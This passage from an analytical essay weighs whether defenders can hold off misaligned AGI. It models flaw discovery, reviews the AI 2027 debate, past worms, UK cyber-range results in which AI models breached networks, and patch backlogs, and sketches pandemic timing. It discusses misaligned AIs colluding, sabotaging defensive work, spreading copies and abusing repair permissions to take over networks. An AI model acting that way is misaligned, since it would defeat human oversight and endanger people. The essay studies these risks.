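In practice, the last flaws are usually harder to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for this does not change the basic pattern. The following variant does not come from their paper, but it shows what remains of the attacker's chances. Let M be the number of flaws. Each side spends effort x and finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), independently of the other side. The expected number that only the attacker finds is

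M(1 − e^(−x))e^(−x)

For M = 100, this gives:

| Effort by each side (x) | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 8.6 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.7 | 99% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.67 | 49% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, more effort by both sides helps the defender, but slowly. At x = 5, the defender has found more than 99% of the flaws, but the attacker still has a 49% chance of finding one that the defender missed. To cut that chance to 1%, both sides' effort has to rise to about 13 times the level at which the attacker does best.

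The low end of the table helps to explain an old dispute about whether defenders gain much by searching for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that they gain little, because attackers have probably not found the flaws that defenders find. This is right at x = 0.1, where the defender's search removes only about a tenth of the attacker's finds, but at x = 3 it removes 95% of them.

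The model assumes a fixed stock of flaws, equal effort and instant repair. If effort were unequal, an attacker with unlimited copies could find all 100 flaws, but could use only those the defender had missed. The extra copies would therefore help greatly against a careless defender but very little against a thorough one. They would raise the number of usable flaws from 8.6 to 90 against a defender at x = 0.1, but only from 0.669 to 0.674 against a defender at x = 5.

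Defence is harder when there are many different systems to protect. If a country runs 1,000 systems, each with its own 100 flaws, attackers can expect to find about 670 usable flaws in total at x = 5. To bring the total below one, defenders would need an effort of about 11.5 on every system, compared with 4.6 for a single system. One search is enough for all systems that share software.

New code also brings new flaws. If 10 appear every month and both sides search at the same steady rate, attackers will find half of them first, however fast the search. But faster searching shortens the time attackers can use a flaw before defenders find it too. If each side takes three months on average to find a flaw, attackers know of about 15 unrepaired flaws at any moment, compared with 0.5 if each side takes three days. If repairs take a month to reach users, though, the number cannot fall below 10,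 however fast both sides search.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is also doubtful, because if both run copies of the same AGI, they will tend to find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this overlap favours the defender, and they think it may be greater for automated tools than for human searchers. An attacker could reduce the overlap by modifying its copies to search in unusual ways, so in this respect self-modification may help attackers more than copying does.

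### What could still favour attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favours attackers over defenders, partly because of the weakest-link problem. Their examples are engineered pathogens, for which cures take time to develop, and power and water systems, whose operators are slow to install repairs. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient, so their claim is narrower than step 4. They therefore propose spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe.

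The weakest-link argument depends on how a defence is arranged. Suppose a system has 50 possible entry points, and each gives an intruder a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 39%. If the intruder has to get through three separate layers like this, the chance falls to 6%. An intruder that fails can try again, but it may be caught first. If defenders have a 20% chance of catching and removing it after each failure, it eventually succeeds about 25% of the time, and if they have an 80% chance, this falls to about 8%.

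If a hundred copies each kept trying until caught, at least one would almost certainly succeed, even at an 8% success rate. Defenders can prevent this only if they learn enough from the early failed attacks to block the remaining copies. This is easier because the copies are similar, unless they have modified themselves.

Layers also help settle a disagreement about Barten and Martin's single domain theorem. Buterin has argued that one offence-dominant domain need not mean failure, because strength in other domains can compensate. A critic asked how cybersecurity could make up for a weakness against pathogens. It can if the attacker has to hack a laboratory to get the pathogen, but not if the attacker can obtain everything without accessing a protected computer.

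People may also prevent defensive AGIs from using their full abilities. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that even powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence in the relevant fields, and people might distrust the good AGIs, give them too few resources, or hesitate to use them aggressively. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience would solve the problem. The alternatives he considers are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that would not let humans correct them.

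Barten and Martin point out that the law also restrains a defensive AI. If it acted illegally, its owners would be liable, and the public might react so strongly that the AI could continue only by taking over the world itself. Max Ra, commenting on Byrnes's earlier series about brain-like AGI, adds that an out-of-control AGI would not have to get different people to agree.

These restraints do the most harm when an attack is fast. If defenders wait a day for approval, an outbreak that doubles every five days grows by 15%. One that doubles every 53 minutes would double 27 times, unless it ran out of machines to infect first. Governments could reduce the delay by authorising certain responses in advance, such as disconnecting infected machines. Byrnes's argument therefore gives good reason to expect defenders to act too late, but the obstacle is political, and a government that took the threat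 seriously could partly remove it.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Both sides of this debate appear in an exchange about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and drones. Buterin replied in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

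Buterin accepts, for the sake of argument, that superhuman AI arrives quickly. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters that make a pandemic much harder to start.

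He makes a similar argument about hacking and persuasion. A superhuman tool for finding flaws helps attackers while only they have it, but once it is widely available, developers can run it on their own code before release. He expects some flaws to remain, because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do, but thinks developers could remove them from systems that lives depend on. People could defend themselves against a superhuman persuader by using a slightly weaker AI of their own to analyse what the persuader tells them. He doesn't promise that these defences would fully succeed, but thinks that if an attack had a good chance of partly failing, that might deter an AI that already had a strong position in the world.

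Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Different places must control their own physical defences, so that the leading AI does not run them all. The AI must be unable to hack them all at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody sees a reason to prepare. He admits that his argument is stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive.

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could prepare against any particular attack. He doubts one would exist, because by then the leading companies might have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. Tom Davidson, another participant, answers that a takeover would need factories and other physical equipment that take years to build, so a six-month lead seems manageable. How much the lead matters depends on the pace of growth. An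 AI whose power doubled every year would be about 1.4 times as powerful as one six months behind. If its power doubled every month, it would be 64 times as powerful.

Another problem, raised by Abram Demski, is that the new defences would come from AIs. If the best AIs were misaligned and allied, they could fail to produce the defences that mattered or build poor versions. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and treating any good idea the AI had missed as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about what the omission meant and would not act on it.

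Lukas Finnveden, who also took part, worries that several misaligned AIs might overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson points out that one of them could side with humans and expose the rest, so the attackers would depend on every member keeping the secret. If each of 20 conspirators had an independent 10% chance of informing on the others, the conspiracy would stay secret only 12% of the time. But the July attack suggests that copies of the same version would not decide independently. Finnveden also doubts that humans would offer an AI enough to make betraying the others worthwhile.

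Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, challenges the idea that defences arrive in time by default. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before it became a problem. His example shows that even when the technology for a defence exists, somebody still has to build the defence and distribute it. Buterin would probably agree, since he wants much more effort to go into doing this.

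Kokotajlo thinks that offence generally beats defence where AI is concerned, but most of his objections to Buterin depend instead on the best AIs all being misaligned, or on one project being far ahead. Buterin mainly assumes that other AIs stay close behind the leader and remain loyal to their users. The exchange therefore gives little support to the claim that a misaligned AGI would defeat aligned AGIs of equal ability, and more to the worry that no such aligned AGIs would exist.

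### Whether the balance has changed before

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed, even when technology has changed. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million, yet attackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy grew. The two growth rates were in line once Tabarrok allowed for the growing share of economic activity that takes place online.

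He finds the same stability in war deaths and biological attacks. The death rate from war varied a lot from year to year between 1400 and 2013, but had almost no long-run trend. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

His tentative explanation is that every attacker must also defend. An invader has to hold what it has conquered, and a hacker needs good security. A misaligned AGI would have to protect the computers it ran on, and if attack is easy, its data centres would be easy targets. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this vulnerability when they propose that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. But an AGI would have less to protect than humanity does, especially if it spread over many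 sites and no longer needed people to run its power stations.

Tabarrok's critics question whether his data measure the balance between attack and defence. Deaths in war depend heavily on how much loss a country will bear before it gives up. Deaths were unusually high in the First World War, even though defence had a strong advantage. The share of online wealth lost to crime is no better a measure, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them.

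Encryption is the critics' best example. In the Second World War, teams of codebreakers read messages that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machines. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break, although a spy may still get the message by stealing a password. This was a large shift towards defence, but it also made online trade possible, so the amount at risk grew along with the protection. Tabarrok's measures would miss a change of this kind. The example counts against both his claim of stability and the idea that better technology always helps attackers.

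Other critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Wartime death rates moved between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year, but a return to the average doesn't help if one swing is large enough to kill everyone. The data are also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to record a shift that had caused human extinction. One critic notes that genome sequencing had been cheap for only about eight years. Eight years without an attack are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of attack of up to 31%.

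Past stability doesn't guarantee future stability if a technology removes the reasons for it. In an online discussion, one participant argued that wars between humans are a poor guide because the winner usually wants a habitable planet afterwards, and that conflicts between humans and buffalo or rats might be more relevant. Cullen O'Keefe, who researches AI law and policy, agreed that this changes the calculation a great deal. He still thought it useful to ask what an AI would have to seize to gain control, and whether people could defend those things. Tabarrok's evidence is a reason to doubt confident predictions that defence will collapse, but it can't rule out a collapse.

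### Predictions of offence dominance in war

Before 1914, many European generals planned for a short war, wrongly expecting the side with the boldest offensive to win. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this belief the "cult of the offensive". Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the common explanation that the generals had failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire, which both sides had, favoured defence. On 22 August 1914 alone, about 27,000 French soldiers died, most of them in failed attacks.

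In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". British planners later feared that a German air attack could kill 600,000 people in 60 days. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole Second World War. Britain had no working radar defence when Baldwin spoke, but radar later let it send its fighters where they were needed.

Baldwin was right that some bombers would get through, but this was not enough to win. An air force that loses 5% of its aircraft on every raid and can't replace them has 21% left after 30 raids. In October 1943 the United States lost 60 of the 291 bombers it sent against the German town of Schweinfurt.

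The two failed forecasts show that experts can misjudge the balance badly even when they know the weapons involved, though two cases cannot show that such forecasts usually fail. France made the opposite mistake of overrating defence in 1940, when it trusted its fortifications and fell within six weeks. Forecasts about AGI must also allow for weapons and defences that don't exist yet.

Offence has stayed ahead of defence in nuclear missiles. In 1983 the United States launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete by shooting them down. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a costly attempt to shift the balance towards defence that failed because an impermeable defence proved unfeasible.

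Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why more investment may not help, using a model of missiles fired at a warship. Let A be the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors, shared equally among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their forces, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. Suppose P is 80% and every surviving missile hits. With ten interceptors against ten missiles, two missiles get through on average, and with 1,000 against 1,000, 200 do. To keep the expected number of hits below one, the defender needs two interceptors per missile in the smaller attack and five in the larger one.

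Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the air with enough interceptors to block every missile's path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defenders against an AGI attack would face a similar problem if they had to stop every attempt separately and a single success would be disastrous. Repairing software is different, because one repair can block every later attempt to use the same flaw.

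## Computer security as a test case

Computer security is worth a close look partly because software can be repaired, and partly because people can test attacks and defences easily and often. Attackers and defenders both work through programs, AI systems can run those programs, and researchers can record every step of a trial. Lohn notes that AI developers can also generate useful training data in this field, for instance by having an AI practise against itself, and thinks AI may have some of its earliest and largest effects here. The field also has almost 40 years of experience with self-copying programs.

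### How earlier worms ended

None of the five well-known worms in this table used AI. Most of the figures are rough estimates.

| Worm | Way in | Spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Flaws in Unix network programs, and weak passwords | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Conficker (2008) | A flaw in Windows | Millions of computers | No reliable total |
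| Mirai (2016) | Factory-set passwords on cameras, routers and similar devices | About 600,000 devices at its peak | No reliable total |
| WannaCry (2017) | A flaw in Windows | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Up to several billion dollars |
| NotPetya (2017) | An infected update to Ukrainian accounting software, then a Windows flaw and stolen passwords | Organisations in Ukraine and multinational companies with offices there | About $10 billion |

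Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first of these. His worm kept infecting machines that already had a copy, which slowed them enough that people noticed. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and shared fixes within days. Many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, so the fixes reached them late.

About a month before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw the worm would exploit, but millions of owners had not installed it. Each infected computer generated a daily list of web addresses and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses, and continued after a new version of the worm increased the list from 250 addresses a day to 50,000. This stopped the operators from using most of the machines but did not remove the worm,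 which was still on hundreds of thousands of them several years later.

Mirai stayed in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. But if the owner left the factory password in place, the worm could reinfect the device within minutes. The three men behind Mirai pleaded guilty in 2017. By then its code was public, and other criminals have used variants of it ever since.

WannaCry largely stopped spreading on its first day because of a feature in its code. Before attacking, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to study the worm and only later learned that he had stopped it. Variants kept circulating, and one halted production at the chipmaker TSMC more than a year later.

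NotPetya had no such switch. It spread mainly inside the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine and wrecked the computers it infected, so it ran out of reachable targets within days. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

Several of these remedies worked only because the worm stayed the same. A patch is less useful against an adaptive worm like Guan and colleagues', and an AI worm might delete a kill switch like WannaCry's from its own code. Blocking the addresses that could send a worm orders achieves little if the worm needs none. Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and security, goes further in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He fears weapons that invent new attacks and vary them while they run, though he gives no example of one.

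Other remedies work however the worm gets in. A worm that travels over a network cannot reach a disconnected machine, and an owner with an offline backup can rebuild after an attack. Dividing a network into isolated parts would have limited NotPetya and would also limit an AI worm. If the worm sends its requests to a company that sells access to AI models, that company can close the worm's account. Closing the account would not stop a worm that carries an open-weight model with it.

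WannaCry infected fewer than one in a thousand of the more than a billion computers running Windows in 2017. But mistakes by the worms' creators exposed the Morris worm early and let Hutchins stop WannaCry. An AGI might not make such mistakes, and the historical record doesn't show that defenders would have done as well without that luck.

### How fast AI attackers are improving

AISI measures the progress of AI attackers with a time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for various hacking tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the estimated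 annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI can't tell by how much, because its tasks have become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit makes the results understate what the models can do, but AISI has timed few people on the longest tasks, so its estimates for those could be wrong in either direction.

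AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must combine many steps into one attack. In The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in a small company network that nobody defends. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

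AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. At the usual 95% confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78%.

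The models had to take control of the company's research network, starting without login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

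The set-up made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services earlier than intended. Most importantly, the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because bigger budgets or better harnesses could improve the results, but it does not apply to their chances against a company with people monitoring for attacks.

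Those chances depend on speed. Suppose a security team notices half of all intrusions within five hours, half of the remaining ones in the next five hours, and so on. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would then finish unnoticed 12% of the time. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would finish unnoticed 48% of the time.

Zero Energy therefore shows that AI can defeat strong passive defences, but it does not test step 4, in which the defenders have equally capable AI. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

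Criminals already use cheaper models in real attacks. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an FBI alert of 13 November about ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to carry out break-ins. Attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, health care providers and others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most ran it on Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, which were cheap and refused few requests. The alert covers attacks the FBI learned of, so it does not show how often ARTEX fails.

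Amazon found one group using ARTEX to steal keys to AI services. The group used the stolen keys to get the computing power it needed to look for more keys, much as Guan and colleagues' worm ran on its victims' hardware. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it, and it kept spreading.

### Finding, fixing and installing

An attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and a company would pay roughly the same to have the model test a similar network before a criminal did. But the defender must then confirm that any flaw the model finds is real, write a fix, check that the fix does not break anything else, and install it on every affected machine. An attacker also has to confirm the flaw but can skip the other steps.

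The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was an early test of automated repair in August 2025. The seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron (Schneier on Security), reports that the systems found the 54 in four hours of computing, but mistakenly describes them as new vulnerabilities. AI could therefore write many of the fixes as well as find the flaws, at least in a contest where the organisers had prepared the software and the tests.

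In ordinary software, human checking takes much longer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in an effort called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model to the public. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

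That share was low partly because many of the reports were recent. The maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. But some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did far better. Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In an earlier project, Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148. Mozilla has advantages that a volunteer maintaining a small library lacks: it controls its own code, employs engineers who know that code well, and can send updates to users automatically.

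The backlog in open-source software grew over the following months. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports after such a review and another 3,225 directly from Anthropic, some of which could be false alarms.

It is disputed how many of these flaws have been fixed. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger and calls this a "staggering failure". VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 possible flaws to get 0.6%, but nobody had yet reviewed most of those or told a maintainer about them. The fixes amount to 4.3% of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received.

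The 4.3% figure is probably too low, because the ledger seems to miss some fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when Anthropic's dashboard already showed 421. With 421 fixes, the share would be 8%, which still leaves most of the reports without a known fix.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. This is a small sample from one project, but it shows that the 94% confirmation rate may not hold for reports that have not been reviewed by outsiders. False reports also take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

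VulnCheck also found that the number of reports marked as duplicates had risen from two to 1,670 in about two months, and suggests that other people found and fixed many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, different searchers often find the same flaws, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software attacks this overlap favours the defender. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck so far knows of two that attackers have exploited. This is mildly reassuring, but the count leaves out flaws that remain secret and attacks that nobody has noticed.

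Large companies have backlogs too. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches released so far. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had a fix. The true share could be quite different, because the partners' figures come from a survey of 33 organisations and one patch may fix several flaws.

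More money and staff can speed up repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind a project called Lightwell. It has fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in basic Java software since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Much of the work is adapting fixes to older versions that customers still run. Volunteers may not have time for this, and many important projects depend on a single person, as Higgins notes in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*.

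### How delay helps attackers

Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Schneier and his co-authors mention researchers who quickly and easily reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. After a fix is published, attackers are racing to exploit the flaw before owners install the fix.

A simple model shows how much each side gains from speed. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch every h days, and that attackers need e days to turn the published fix into a working attack. The share of machines still open when the attack is ready is 2^(−e/h). The average time for which a machine is open to attack is

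(h / ln 2) × 2^(−e/h) days

| Half of the remaining machines patched every | Attack ready after | Machines still open at that point | Average time open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 22 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 98% | 42 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 97% | 34 hours |

If patching stays slow, attackers who need a day instead of a month almost double the average time that machines are open to attack. Further speed gains them little, because even an instant attack would raise the average only to 43 days. Defenders who need a day instead of a month cut the average to less than two days, however fast the attackers are. This supports Haigh's advice to patch within hours rather than days, although it covers only flaws that attackers learn about from the fix. Against flaws that attackers discover first, defenders need the other measures he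 recommends, such as constant monitoring and a plan for isolating infected systems.

Another assumption in the model is that every machine eventually gets the patch. Power stations, factories and hospitals often keep equipment for decades, sometimes long after its maker has stopped supplying fixes. Operators may also be unable to restart a system to install a patch if it has to run all day. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital that cannot give up an old scanner can usually put it on a separate network.

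Household devices are harder to protect because often nobody is responsible for them. The maker of a cheap camera may never publish a fix, and the owner may not know it needs one. If 5% of 10 million such devices are never patched, 500,000 stay vulnerable, nearly as many as Mirai infected at its peak. Better AI for finding flaws does little to protect these devices, since their flaws are often already public.

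### The head start from restricted models

A developer can give defenders time to make repairs by restricting access to its strongest model. Anthropic gave this reason for starting Glasswing, and warned that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to using them safely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. In October the company merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of vetted access. The least restricted level is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

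Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can download a comparable model. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading models, and he expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders now seem to have less time.

Because the leading models are also improving faster, a shorter gap in time can leave their lead in ability about the same. If time horizons double every eight months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If they double every 4.7 months, a model five months behind can handle tasks 48% as long. The defenders' lead in ability is about the same in both cases, but they have three fewer months to use it.

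To benefit from the head start, defenders have to install fixes before it ends. With a lag of four to six months, open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and October 2026. Going by the survey's figures, perhaps 7% of the known flaws had a fix by early October. Defenders had used most of the head start to find flaws. Finding them is still useful if defenders can repair the most dangerous ones first, but a long list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

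Restricting access does not stop a government or company that has built its own strong model. And if Mythos Preview had been misaligned, Glasswing would have given it access to code at about 200 important organisations.

### How the balance may shift

Lohn gives nine arguments for each side, but they do not simply cancel out. He calls his assessments preliminary, and the results of 2026 have strengthened some of the arguments and weakened others. One argument for defenders is that attacks take time, but this protects them less when an attack takes hours rather than weeks. Defenders can also arrange and observe their own networks, which should still help them, but nobody was observing Zero Energy. Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy as advantages for attackers, and the slow repairs in Glasswing fit both arguments.

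Lohn also considers how widely each advance in AI is available, from models with controlled access to models that anyone can obtain. The same model can give attackers or defenders the advantage, depending on who has it. Mythos Preview mainly helped defenders while Anthropic chose its users, and it might have helped attackers more if Anthropic had published the weights.

Schneier and his co-authors believe that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI threatens to "tip the scales completely". They sketch four overlapping stages in which defenders might catch up. First, AI helps researchers find flaws. Second, companies turn this work into a routine service. Third, they make it part of software development, so that they repair flaws before release. Fourth, organisations use AI to find and repair flaws in the programs they already run, without waiting for the vendor. The authors call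 all of this speculation.

The first stage has arrived, and parts of the next two are visible. Companies used an Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks of its release in 2026, and the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. These are Anthropic's figures, and it has an interest in showing that its models help defenders. Still, they suggest that repairs can speed up considerably when the code's owner makes them.

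The evidence therefore supports a temporary advantage for attackers, lasting as long as AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. It gives much less support to a permanent advantage, because most of the delay in fixing flaws comes from a shortage of people to check and install fixes. AGI could do much of that work, although it could not patch a device that accepts no updates.

The fourth stage would shorten the delay most, but it has drawbacks. Schneier and his co-authors ask whether the AI's patches would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable if they were not. To repair programs without waiting for approval, the AI would also need permission to change almost anything on the network. A misaligned AI could use that permission to take over the network without having to break in first.

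## Pathogens, nuclear weapons and other physical attacks

A company can restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths are permanent and a wrecked power station may take years to rebuild. Physical defences are also harder to copy than software. Once an AGI has written a patch, sending it to a billion computers costs very little. Vaccinating a billion people takes at least a billion doses, and somebody has to make, transport and inject each one. A million copies of an AGI might design the vaccine in an afternoon, but testing and manufacturing it could still take months.

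This makes step 4 more plausible for attacks on bodies than for attacks on computers. But attackers also need laboratories, materials and machines, which copying an AGI does not provide.

### The timing problem in biology

Suppose one person catches a new disease and the number of cases doubles every three days. After 33 doublings, or 99 days, the number would exceed the world's population of about 8.2 billion. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. If the new disease spread unchecked, even a vaccine that met CEPI's target would come too late for most people.

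The calculation overstates the danger in some ways. Infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease, so its spread slows before everyone is infected. People also stay at home when their neighbours fall ill, a disease takes time to travel between distant places, and not every infection is fatal.

The calculation is too optimistic in other ways. The 100 days start when somebody recognises the threat, which may be weeks after the first case, and a finished vaccine still has to reach billions of people. An attacker could also infect many people at once. Starting with 1,000 cases instead of one skips about ten doublings, or 30 days.

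Early defence therefore depends on measures that work before anyone has identified the pathogen, such as masks, air filtration and surveillance for unusual illness. The growth model for AI copies also shows how much these measures have to achieve. Let d be the doubling time and T the average time for which a person is infectious. The reproduction number is then

R = 1 + T ln 2 / d

If people are infectious for five days on average, a disease whose cases double every three days has an R of about 2.2. Without countermeasures, it would eventually infect about 83% of people. The outbreak stops growing if masks, filters and other measures cut transmission by at least 1 − 1/R, or 54%.

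Smaller cuts also help a great deal. Suppose that surveillance detects the disease when 1,000 people are infected, that the measures start the same day, and that a vaccine arrives 100 days later:

| Cut in transmission | New doubling time | People infected when the vaccine arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | Epidemic past its peak, most people already infected |
| 30% | 6.8 days | 26 million |
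| 40% | 11.8 days | 350,000 |
| 50% | 45 days | 4,700 |
| 54% or more | No growth | 1,000 or fewer |

A 50% cut leaves over 5,000 times fewer people infected than a 30% cut. Detecting the disease three days earlier would halve every figure of 26 million or less. Real measures would start later in some places than in others, and people would follow them unevenly. Masks and air filters also do little against diseases that spread through water, food or insect bites.

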